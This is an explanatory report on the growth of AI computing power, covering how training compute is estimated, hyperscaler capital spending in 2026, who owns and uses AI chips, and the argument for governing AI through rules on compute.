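# Investment in AI computing power and the lag in its oversight

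## What compute is and what the argument claims

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI). It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres, and it is a large share of costs for the companies that build the most capable models. The biggest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. Many people argue that public oversight is not keeping up with this growth, and that compute is a good place to apply rules. Researchers call this approach compute governance, which means overseeing AI through rules on chips, data centres or training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for it at length.

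### Training and running a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Developers set these numbers by training the model rather than by hand. They feed it text cut into tokens (words or parts of words), compare its predictions with the real next token, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this across trillions of tokens in a process called a training run. Most of the run is pre-training, in which the model only learns to predict text. In post-training, the developer then tunes the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills, such as writing code.

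Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a useful example because Meta published an unusual amount about how it built the model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, the model has 405 billion parameters, far too many to fit in one chip's memory, so Meta split the work across up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Each server held eight chips and each rack held two servers, and a fast network let the chips exchange results after every training step. A data centre is the building that supplies the chips' power, cooling and cabling. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. With the usual allowances for servers and cooling, 16,384 of them need about 23 megawatts, roughly what tens of thousands of American households consume.

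After training, the company puts the model to use, and every answer the model produces takes further computation, called inference. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a popular service answers millions of people, and Sastry and colleagues concluded that inference already used most AI compute. They cited Google, where inference made up 60 per cent of the energy used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's cloud business, which put inference at 90 per cent of its workload. Those figures predate the present generation of models and come from firms with large consumer or cloud businesses, so they are weak evidence of how a frontier developer, a company that trains some of the most capable models, divides its chips between training and inference today.

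Such developers also spend heavily on experiments. In Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, explains that a developer wants to be sure of its methods before it commits to a long and costly run. Published figures for a model's training compute normally cover the final version but not those experiments, so they can be much smaller than the total compute the company used to develop the model.

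### Units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is a total counted in FLOP, while a chip's speed is a rate counted in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so the two relate as distance does to speed. They are easy to confuse because some authors write "FLOPs" for the total and others write "FLOPS" for the rate. An H100 can do nearly 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used for Llama. Some older papers give totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day, or about 10^20 FLOP.

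Analysts use the H100-equivalent to add up chips of different makes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and hardware, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

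The H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic speed, although memory and networking also limit what a chip can do. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A count of H100-equivalents would have missed much of the increase in agent capacity.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

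The first method counts operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which makes the prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP, because the computer has to calculate how the error depends on both the parameters of each layer and the inputs to that layer.

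Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta's paper reports the same figure, which is nearly four times the 10^25 FLOP at which extra duties begin under European Union law. The formula also gives a close estimate for GPT-3, an older model that OpenAI published in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists it at 3.14 × 10^23. Llama 3.1 405B took about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3 had four years earlier.

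The same reasoning applies to inference, which is running a trained model. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of the compute needed to train on that token. Llama 3.1 405B would have to process about 47 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on, before running it had used as much compute as training it.

Many current models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token. For these models, the formula should count only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows this convention when it compares the training compute of other developers' models. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token.

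The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and Epoch AI puts the usual range for large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent. Meta reached 41 per cent when it used 16,384 H100s, getting about 400 × 10^12 FLOP/s from each chip and about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s in total. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days, without interruptions. Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone.

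Epoch prefers the first method where it has the details, since the second usually requires a guess at utilisation. That guess is a minor source of error compared with secrecy, because many developers publish neither the size of their models nor the hardware they used. Epoch therefore grades its estimates by how certain they are. It is 90 per cent confident that its best estimates are within a factor of 3 of the truth, in either direction, and that its most speculative ones are within a factor of about 31. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023 and used as the baseline in many forecasts, is in the speculative group because Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports of its training time and hardware.

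### The argument in five claims

The case for compute governance runs through five claims.

1. Private spending makes the compute behind frontier models grow several-fold a year.
2. More compute brings capabilities that can do serious harm.
3. Public oversight grows more slowly.
4. Compute is concentrated and measurable enough for public authorities to oversee it.
5. Rules should therefore attach to compute.

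Claims 1 to 3 are a diagnosis, and claims 4 and 5 propose a remedy. Someone might agree that AI is becoming dangerous faster than governments can respond, but reject the remedy because they prefer rules based on what a model can do in tests, however much compute went into it. People can also support parts of the remedy without believing that oversight has fallen behind. For example, governments already subsidise compute for universities, and the United States restricts chip exports to China to slow a rival's military technology.

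Claim 1 has the strongest evidence. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and attributes most of that growth to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware. It puts the rate for frontier language models since 2020 at about 5-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. When Sastry and colleagues published in February 2024, no publicly known model had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first to exceed that, a year later.

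The "therefore" between claim 4 and claim 5 is too strong, because being able to measure something is not a reason to regulate it. Claim 5 also requires that compute track danger closely enough for rules based on it to cover the right models, and that the benefits of those rules outweigh their drawbacks. Most of the serious disagreement about compute governance is over these conditions.

### The case for compute as a lever

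Sastry and eighteen co-authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutes begin by observing that developers need compute, data and algorithms to build a model, and that data and algorithms are hard to control. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published method at almost no cost, and the owner cannot take the copies back. They cite the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and while one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use that capacity. From this contrast they derive four properties that make compute governable.

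- **Detectable.** A frontier training run needs thousands of chips and many megawatts of power, in buildings that can cover several football fields.
- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, in the crudest case by unplugging it.
- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and network bandwidth.
- **Concentrated in supply.** Very few companies dominate key steps in chip production, and a single manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

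A government could use these properties in three ways. It could gain visibility into who is building what, for instance through compulsory reports of large training runs or an international register of chips. It could change the allocation of compute, by giving researchers subsidised access or by altering the overall pace of progress. It could also enforce rules, for instance through technical limits on how many chips can work together, or a lock that lets a risky training run begin only when several parties agree.

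The authors offered these measures as illustrations and disagreed about which, if any, would be desirable. They also listed ways compute rules could go wrong. Monitoring can expose private data and trade secrets, and control over chips can concentrate power. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and some specialised models, including military ones, may be dangerous with very little compute. For these reasons, they recommended leaving small-scale computing alone and reserving compute controls for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a shorter piece for a general audience, argued that compute deserves particular attention because governing it is feasible.

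How feasible it is to measure computing power depends on who is measuring. Sastry and colleagues wrote that it "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". The owner of the chips can plainly measure it easily, but outsiders are much less able to, as Epoch's wide margin for GPT-4 illustrates. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering review of the proposed mechanisms, accepts that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Claim 4 therefore currently holds for measurement but largely fails for verification.

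### The CNAS projection

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, published in March 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, projected how far the training compute of the largest AI models could grow before companies reached the limits of their budgets. At the time, that compute was doubling every seven months and the models' cost every ten. Extending these trends, the report projected that frontier models could use about 1,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s. It projected that private money could pay for this growth and that chip-making would need no fundamental breakthrough. Counting better algorithms as well, it projected about a millionfold increase in "effective" compute.

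CNAS reached the conclusion in claim 3 that a government that waits for concrete harm will almost certainly regulate too late, because policymaking is slow and new capabilities are hard to predict. It was more cautious about the remedy. It expected the cost of reaching a given capability level to fall about a thousandfold within five years, and developers cut off from better chips to lag the frontier by only two or three years. Restrictions on compute would therefore slow the spread of dangerous capabilities but not stop it, so CNAS advised pairing them with rules on the models.

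The projection is now more than two years old, and the period it covers has not ended. In mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, another xAI model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is some 25 times Epoch's central estimate for GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25. A doubling every seven months from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would have produced a 16-fold increase by July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, and a 50-fold increase by July 2026. Grok 4 was therefore ahead of the projected rate when it was released, but a year later the largest known run was behind it. Growth in the size of single training runs may have slowed, or the shortfall may only reflect the fact that developers now disclose less.

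A chip shortage may not be what stops the trend. In a separate study of limits to growth, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 chip production could support a training run 5,000 to 300,000 times the size of GPT-4's, though this range describes what manufacturers could supply and does not predict demand. The size of GPT-4's training run is also uncertain. If it took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well within Epoch's margin of error, Grok 4 used only ten times as much compute, and a thousandfold increase is correspondingly further away.

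## How investment becomes computing power

Growth in frontier compute depends on private spending, but turning money into computing power takes time. A company has to raise the money, order chips, find a building with enough electricity, install the chips and decide what to run on them. Most of these steps need the agreement of someone outside the company, and a public authority could in principle ask questions at each of those points.

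### From money to working chips

Companies pay for compute out of revenue where they can, and otherwise they borrow or sell shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did all three in the third quarter of 2026. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash, it borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes, and it raised $12.4 billion from new shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. Its capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, was $51.4 billion that quarter, mainly for servers and data centres.

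OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies. Their customers' payments help cover the rent, which the cloud companies spend on more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its compute bill reportedly rose from about $3 billion that quarter to $6 billion the next, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

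A company's board approves budgets of this size and any large borrowing. Lenders then judge whether the company can repay them. Alphabet earmarked the proceeds of its notes for general corporate purposes, so the buyers had no say over which data centres it would build or which models it would train there.

Companies then order chips and sign leases, committing themselves years ahead. *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of the companies' spending, reported that at the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, mostly leases that had not yet begun (Fitzgerald, 2026). *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* put the total at $1.08 trillion, some of it due after 2031 (Rijo, 2026). That total is more than five times what Alphabet plans to spend this year. Meta has agreed to fund a fifth of the $41 billion expected cost of data centres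 in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease those in Louisiana from 2029 and those in Texas from 2028.

A chip supplier has to accept the order and a landlord has to accept the lease. A bank that lends to a data-centre project mainly considers whether the tenant will pay rent for long enough to cover the loan. Governments are involved at this step mostly when chips cross a border, because the United States requires export licences for some destinations. Those licences depend on the buyer and the intended use of the chips.

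The building also needs power, and in the United States the local utility has to agree to connect it, often together with the regional grid operator. Engineers study how much electricity the site will draw and which new lines or substations it will need. A local authority decides on land use and building permits, and an environmental regulator usually has to approve large on-site generators. Some authorities have begun to restrict data centres or make them pay more towards the grid because of concerns about land, noise and household electricity bills. More spending does not always speed up this stage. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside firms delivered capacity late.

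Once a site has power, installation can be quick. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it began earning income from hardware about three months after delivery, and by late that year it had cut the delay to weeks. Chips still spend long enough in transit and storage that sales figures overstate the computing power in use. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

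Finally, the company divides its working chips between research, training and serving customers. Its managers alone decide the split and can change it from week to week. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish theirs. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders and runs Google's own models for corporate customers. According to outside estimates for mid-2025, Meta used about half of its AI chips for frontier models and the other half for the systems that choose advertisements and posts for its users.

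The lenders, landlords, utilities and planning officers in this chain do not need to know what model the company will train, and often nobody could tell them, because a data centre's use can change after it is built. xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and used it for its own models, but in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. Anything xAI had told the local utility about its own training plans for the site would now be out of date. The European Union's duties for models above 10^25 FLOP apply to the developer and play no part in financing or building a data centre.

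A government that wanted to use these approvals for oversight would therefore have to ask questions that companies can answer at that stage. Meta could hardly describe today the models it will train in Texas in 2028, but it could say how many chips the site will hold, how much power they will draw and who will have the right to use them.

### What the companies spent in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent just over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Google $51.4 billion and Meta $34.9 billion, which leaves about $45 billion for Microsoft. The four companies have told investors to expect a combined $720 billion to $740 billion for the whole year, up from about $640 billion in January. They had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, so the forecast implies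 at least another $200 billion in the last three months.

Oracle is the fifth of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* draws on the five companies' filings with the American securities regulator. It put their purchases of property and equipment at $230.4 billion in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier.

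The two totals are not exactly comparable, because Fitzgerald includes finance leases, under which a company pays for equipment in instalments and treats it as its own. Oracle's financial quarters also end a month before the other companies'. Both totals include spending on things other than AI. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, noted that Amazon's plan to spend $220 billion this year covers robots and satellites as well as data centres, and Fitzgerald attributes only $51.1 billion of Amazon's third-quarter spending to its cloud business. The totals also leave out some AI spending. When a company rents a finished data centre, as Meta will in Louisiana, much of the construction cost may appear only in somebody else's accounts.

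Company filings are the best evidence for past spending, partly because second-hand reports mix up reporting periods. IT-Online, relaying figures from the data firm GlobalData, compared Alphabet's revenue of $127.6 billion for one quarter with its capital expenditure of $132 billion for nine months. Alphabet's capital expenditure is actually about 40 per cent of its revenue, but the comparison makes it appear to exceed revenue.

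Totals for the full year differ mainly in the companies they cover. The market research firm TrendForce includes four Chinese companies in its 14 October forecast, reported in EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The asset manager Vanguard plots analysts' average forecasts in *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Dell'Oro, another research firm, has the widest count in its June outlook, which appears in ComSoc Techblog's *Dell’Oro* (2026).

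| Source | Whose spending | 2026 total |
|---|---|---|
| Company guidance, added up by Fitzgerald | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion |
| Analysts' consensus, from Vanguard | Hyperscalers | $777 billion |
| TrendForce, reported by EconoTimes | The same four, Oracle, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent | $957 billion |
| Dell'Oro, reported by ComSoc Techblog | Data centres worldwide | More than $1 trillion |

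TrendForce expects its nine companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, a further rise of 60 per cent. Its past forecasts suggest that this figure is highly uncertain. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast a little over half of what TrendForce now expects for 2026. That forecast left out ByteDance, but one company cannot account for the gap of more than $400 billion. By May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) had raised the figure to $830 billion, with ByteDance included.

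### How much computing power the money buys

Spending can rise faster than computing power when prices rise, as they did in 2026. TrendForce attributed its latest forecast increase to higher server prices, higher component prices during a shortage, and suppliers wanting part of their money in advance, none of which adds chips. It expects revenue from AI servers to grow from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027 while the number shipped grows by almost 36 per cent, so the average price of a server would rise by about 40 per cent. That increase reflects both more powerful machines and inflation.

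The whole server market shows the same pattern. According to IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026), spending on servers rose 52 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the number of servers rose only 15.4 per cent. IDC attributes most of the growth to richer configurations and higher component costs, but does not separate the two. In May, TrendForce estimated that rising component prices accounted for about $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion spending plan.

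Memory chips are the main cause. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), published in August, forecast that memory would account for 47 per cent of the cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, while total spending rose by 50 per cent. If both figures are right, spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, will fall by about 9 per cent in 2027. That is hard to reconcile with a 36 per cent rise in server shipments. The 68 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with Alphabet's accounts, in which all servers and networking equipment together made up about 65 per cent of investment in technical infrastructure last quarter and buildings made up the rest. The forecast for 2027 is probably too high, but even a much smaller rise in memory's share would mean that a dollar buys less computing power than past trends suggest.

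Physical measures avoid the problem of prices. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work per watt, so Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster, by about fourfold a year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 400,000 and then 1.7 million. These estimates depend on assumptions about which chips OpenAI was using. Epoch AI cross-checked them against OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill for 2025 and got a similar answer using plausible rental prices.

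For the world as a whole, Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. It explains the trend with two growth rates. Hyperscalers have raised capital expenditure by about 70 per cent a year, and a dollar has bought about 30 per cent more computing power each year. Multiplying the two gives

1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2,

so companies would add about 2.2 times as much new capacity each year as they did the year before. The actual increase in 2025 was larger, at about 2.7 times, and Epoch AI treats the rule as good only for a range of two to three.

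The factor of 2.2 applies to new purchases. The total stock can grow faster or more slowly, depending on how large those purchases are relative to what companies already own. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after tripling its stock that year, buyers had acquired about 13 million of them in 2025. Buying 2.2 times as many in 2026 would add about 29 million, for a total of about 49 million, or 2.5 times the stock a year earlier. If purchases grew at the same rate in 2027, the stock would grow 2.3-fold that year, with growth approaching 2.2-fold in later years. This arithmetic ignores the retirement of old chips, which matters little while most of the stock is new.

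Both growth rates are in doubt for 2026. Spending is rising by much more than 70 per cent, and higher memory prices have probably pushed the gain in computing power per dollar below 30 per cent. These changes partly offset each other, so another year of two- to threefold growth is still a reasonable estimate.

### Whether the growth can last

The companies have started to spend more cash than their operations generate. PYMNTS Intelligence found that the five hyperscalers' purchases exceeded their operating cash flow by $31.8 billion in the latest quarter, and that only Microsoft's operating cash flow covered its purchases. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus purchases of property and equipment. Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier. Its operating cash flow rose 29 per cent to $168.3 billion,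 but its purchases rose by $94.8 billion, mainly because of AI.

Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter. That included a $5.2 billion payment for an old European competition fine, but free cash flow would still have been negative without it. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* reported that analysts polled by the data provider Fiscal.ai expect it to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027.

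These companies can sustain shortfalls of this size for some time. Cash from operations still covered about 86 per cent of the five companies' spending. Alphabet holds $265.1 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover deficits the size of the latest quarter's for seven years. Its deficit will probably grow in the final quarter, however, when its guidance implies spending of $63 billion to $73 billion. Oracle depends more on outside money. It borrowed $43 billion and raised $5 billion by selling shares in its 2026 financial year, according to GlobalData.

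Investors are losing patience with hyperscalers' capital spending. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, reported by PYMNTS Intelligence, 52 per cent expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capital spending cut within six months. Only 16 per cent wanted companies to increase such spending, the smallest share since May 2020. The first result is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks, because one company could trim its plans while the total kept rising. Microsoft's $5 billion reduction in October, for instance, barely changed the total and came from late deliveries.

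Customers still want more capacity. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects its cloud business to grow by 40 per cent in each of the next two years. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budgets. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, which suggests a shortage of chips. This evidence concerns present demand, but the companies building capacity are now signing contracts for chips and buildings they will use in 2028 and beyond. Vanguard plots consensus forecasts in which spending levels off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

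Epoch AI has a different reason to expect slower growth, which would apply even if investors stayed enthusiastic. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Because they started from such a small share, they could grow their compute about fourfold a year while the world total only tripled, by renting chips that would otherwise have gone to other users. They cannot do this for long. If they begin with 20 per cent and both growth rates hold, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent in five. If other frontier developers expand just as fast, they will all run out of other users' chips to rent sooner.

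After that, the leading developers could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $4 trillion in 2029, or nearly 4 per cent of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

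The arithmetic is sound, but the timing depends on how easily the leading developers can outbid everyone else. Much of the remaining compute runs advertising systems that earn Google and Meta large profits, and neither company has much reason to give it up. The leading developers' growth could therefore slow well before they reach 80 per cent. Training compute alone could keep growing a little longer if a developer moved chips from serving customers to training.

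A slowdown in spending would take years to stop the growth of compute. If the companies held their spending flat in 2027, the 30 per cent improvement in chips alone would let them buy about 38 million H100-equivalents, and the world's stock would still grow by about 77 per cent. If they cut spending by 30 per cent, the stock would grow by about 54 per cent. Developers would also keep improving their methods, and could train new models on the chips they already had.

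The argument's first claim, that growth is several-fold a year, would still become weaker. How much this matters to governments depends on how far growth slows. The largest known training run is already about 25 times the size of GPT-4's, so another 40-fold increase would reach the thousandfold growth that CNAS projected for the late 2020s or early 2030s. If the largest runs grew 2.2-fold a year from mid-2026, they would reach it in early 2031, still within that period. At 1.5-fold a year, roughly the rate that flat spending would lead to after two or three years, they would reach it in 2035. Legislators would then have about four more years to prepare for models of that size, though better algorithms could shorten that time.

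## Who holds the computing power

The five hyperscalers pay for most new AI chips, but many of those chips run other companies' models. OpenAI, for example, trains on chips that Nvidia designed and that Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave own. Rules on compute therefore apply to different companies depending on the activity being regulated. A duty to report large training runs applies to the company using the chips, a duty to check customers applies to the company that owns them, and an export licence requirement applies to the supplier.

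### Ownership

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An earlier estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter was about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent. The difference probably comes from a correction that Epoch AI (2026) made in April, after finding that it had counted about a million of Oracle's H100-equivalents twice. Removing a million from a total of 21 million raises a share of two-thirds to 70 per cent.

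Companies rarely say how many chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates the number from sales. Nvidia has said its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how that half divides between them, and Epoch AI adjusts their estimates using the companies' capital expenditure. For instance, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 revenue from 11 to about 13 per cent, because the lower figure implied that Nvidia chips had become a smaller part of Meta's spending during an AI boom. Epoch AI also adjusts for discounts to hyperscalers. If hyperscalers make up half the market and pay a fraction *d* less than other buyers, each dollar buys them (1 − 0.5*d*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price implies. A discount of 5 to 10 per cent gives them 3 to 6 per cent more chips.

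The hyperscalers own about 60 per cent of the world's computing power from Nvidia chips. Their share of all computing power is higher because Google and Amazon also design chips and, until 2026, kept nearly all of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, with almost 4 million coming from its own chips. CoreWeave, probably the sixth-largest owner, had about 850,000.

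These estimates can change substantially when a company discloses new information. In March, Epoch AI (2026) cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published its own figures. The reduction amounted to roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing power as CoreWeave's whole fleet.

Epoch AI also does not apply strict legal criteria for ownership, and it credits rented chips to the cloud company. Outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion site. A regulator that needed to serve a legal notice could not rely on these figures alone to identify the owner.

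### Use

In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's supply. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated each developer's compute at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX has bought.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used (median) | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
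|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

The medians add up to 6.1 million. That is 38 per cent of the world's working AI compute if installation takes one quarter, and 51 per cent if it takes two. The share is therefore likely, but not certain, to be under half.

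The evidence is much better for some developers than for others. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. The figure for Anthropic starts from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI pays for Nvidia's. The range for Google DeepMind is wide because Google does not say how much of its compute DeepMind gets.

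It is also unclear which chips to count. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and counting the chips it uses for this could add up to 25 per cent to OpenAI's total. Epoch AI leaves them out because OpenAI does not pay for them, but it includes the equivalent chips for Anthropic, which does pay.

OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between serving users and research, which includes training. Even half of a fleet this size is enormous by the standards of a few years ago. At 40 per cent utilisation, a million H100-equivalents could in principle repeat GPT-4's training run in about 14 hours. On the one-quarter assumption, there were about 10 million chips outside the five developers' hands, and someone who rented 1 per cent of them could train a model of GPT-4's size in about six days. Concentration among the leading developers makes the very largest training runs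 easier to find, but it does much less to narrow down who can train models that were at the frontier in 2023.

Use may become more concentrated even if ownership does not. In Epoch AI's illustration, fourfold growth at OpenAI and Anthropic against threefold growth worldwide multiplies their 20 per cent share by 4/3 each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

The two companies' share doubles when (4/3)^*t* = 2, so *t* = ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years. The September medians put their starting share at 18 per cent on the one-quarter assumption, which barely changes the illustration. The growth advantage matters far more. If the pair grew only 15 per cent faster than the world, doubling would take five years. If all five developers started at 38 per cent and kept the full advantage, they would be using every AI chip in the world by spring 2029. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports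 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, so the assumed growth advantage is reasonable for now.

The owners and users of computing power are becoming harder to tell apart. Anthropic rents capacity from Google, whose DeepMind division competes with it. SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Meta uses its own chips and also rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents some of it to its own customers, so the owners of that capacity may have no dealings with whoever is using it to train a model.

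### Countries and governments

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) uses public information on about 500 machines that entered service from 2019 to early 2025. It includes any system with AI chips and at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system at the time. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the machines' total performance and China about 15 per cent. Companies' share of the total had risen from under 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent, while the share held by governments and universities had fallen from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent.

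The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and the coverage is uneven, with about half of Meta's machines included and none of Apple's. Governments usually publicise their machines more than companies do, so the real corporate share is probably higher. The shift from public to private ownership is too large for these gaps to explain, but they may explain smaller changes. China's share, for example, appears to reach 40 per cent in early 2022 and then fall, and the researchers could not tell whether the change was real.

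The size of the US lead also depends on the unit. The 75 and 15 per cent shares are based on performance in 16-bit arithmetic and put the United States ahead of China by five to one. In H100-equivalents, which also account for faster low-precision arithmetic, the dataset's totals are 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China, a lead of nearly eight to one.

Pilz and colleagues count machines by location, which may not be where their owners or users are. Counting by ownership, Epoch AI more recently estimated that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That excludes the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI puts at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, as well as chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts owned, smuggled and rented chips and arrives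 at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million. Its 90 per cent range is 1.8 to 4.8 million. The two estimates use different methods, but together they suggest that China has access to more than twice the compute its companies officially own.

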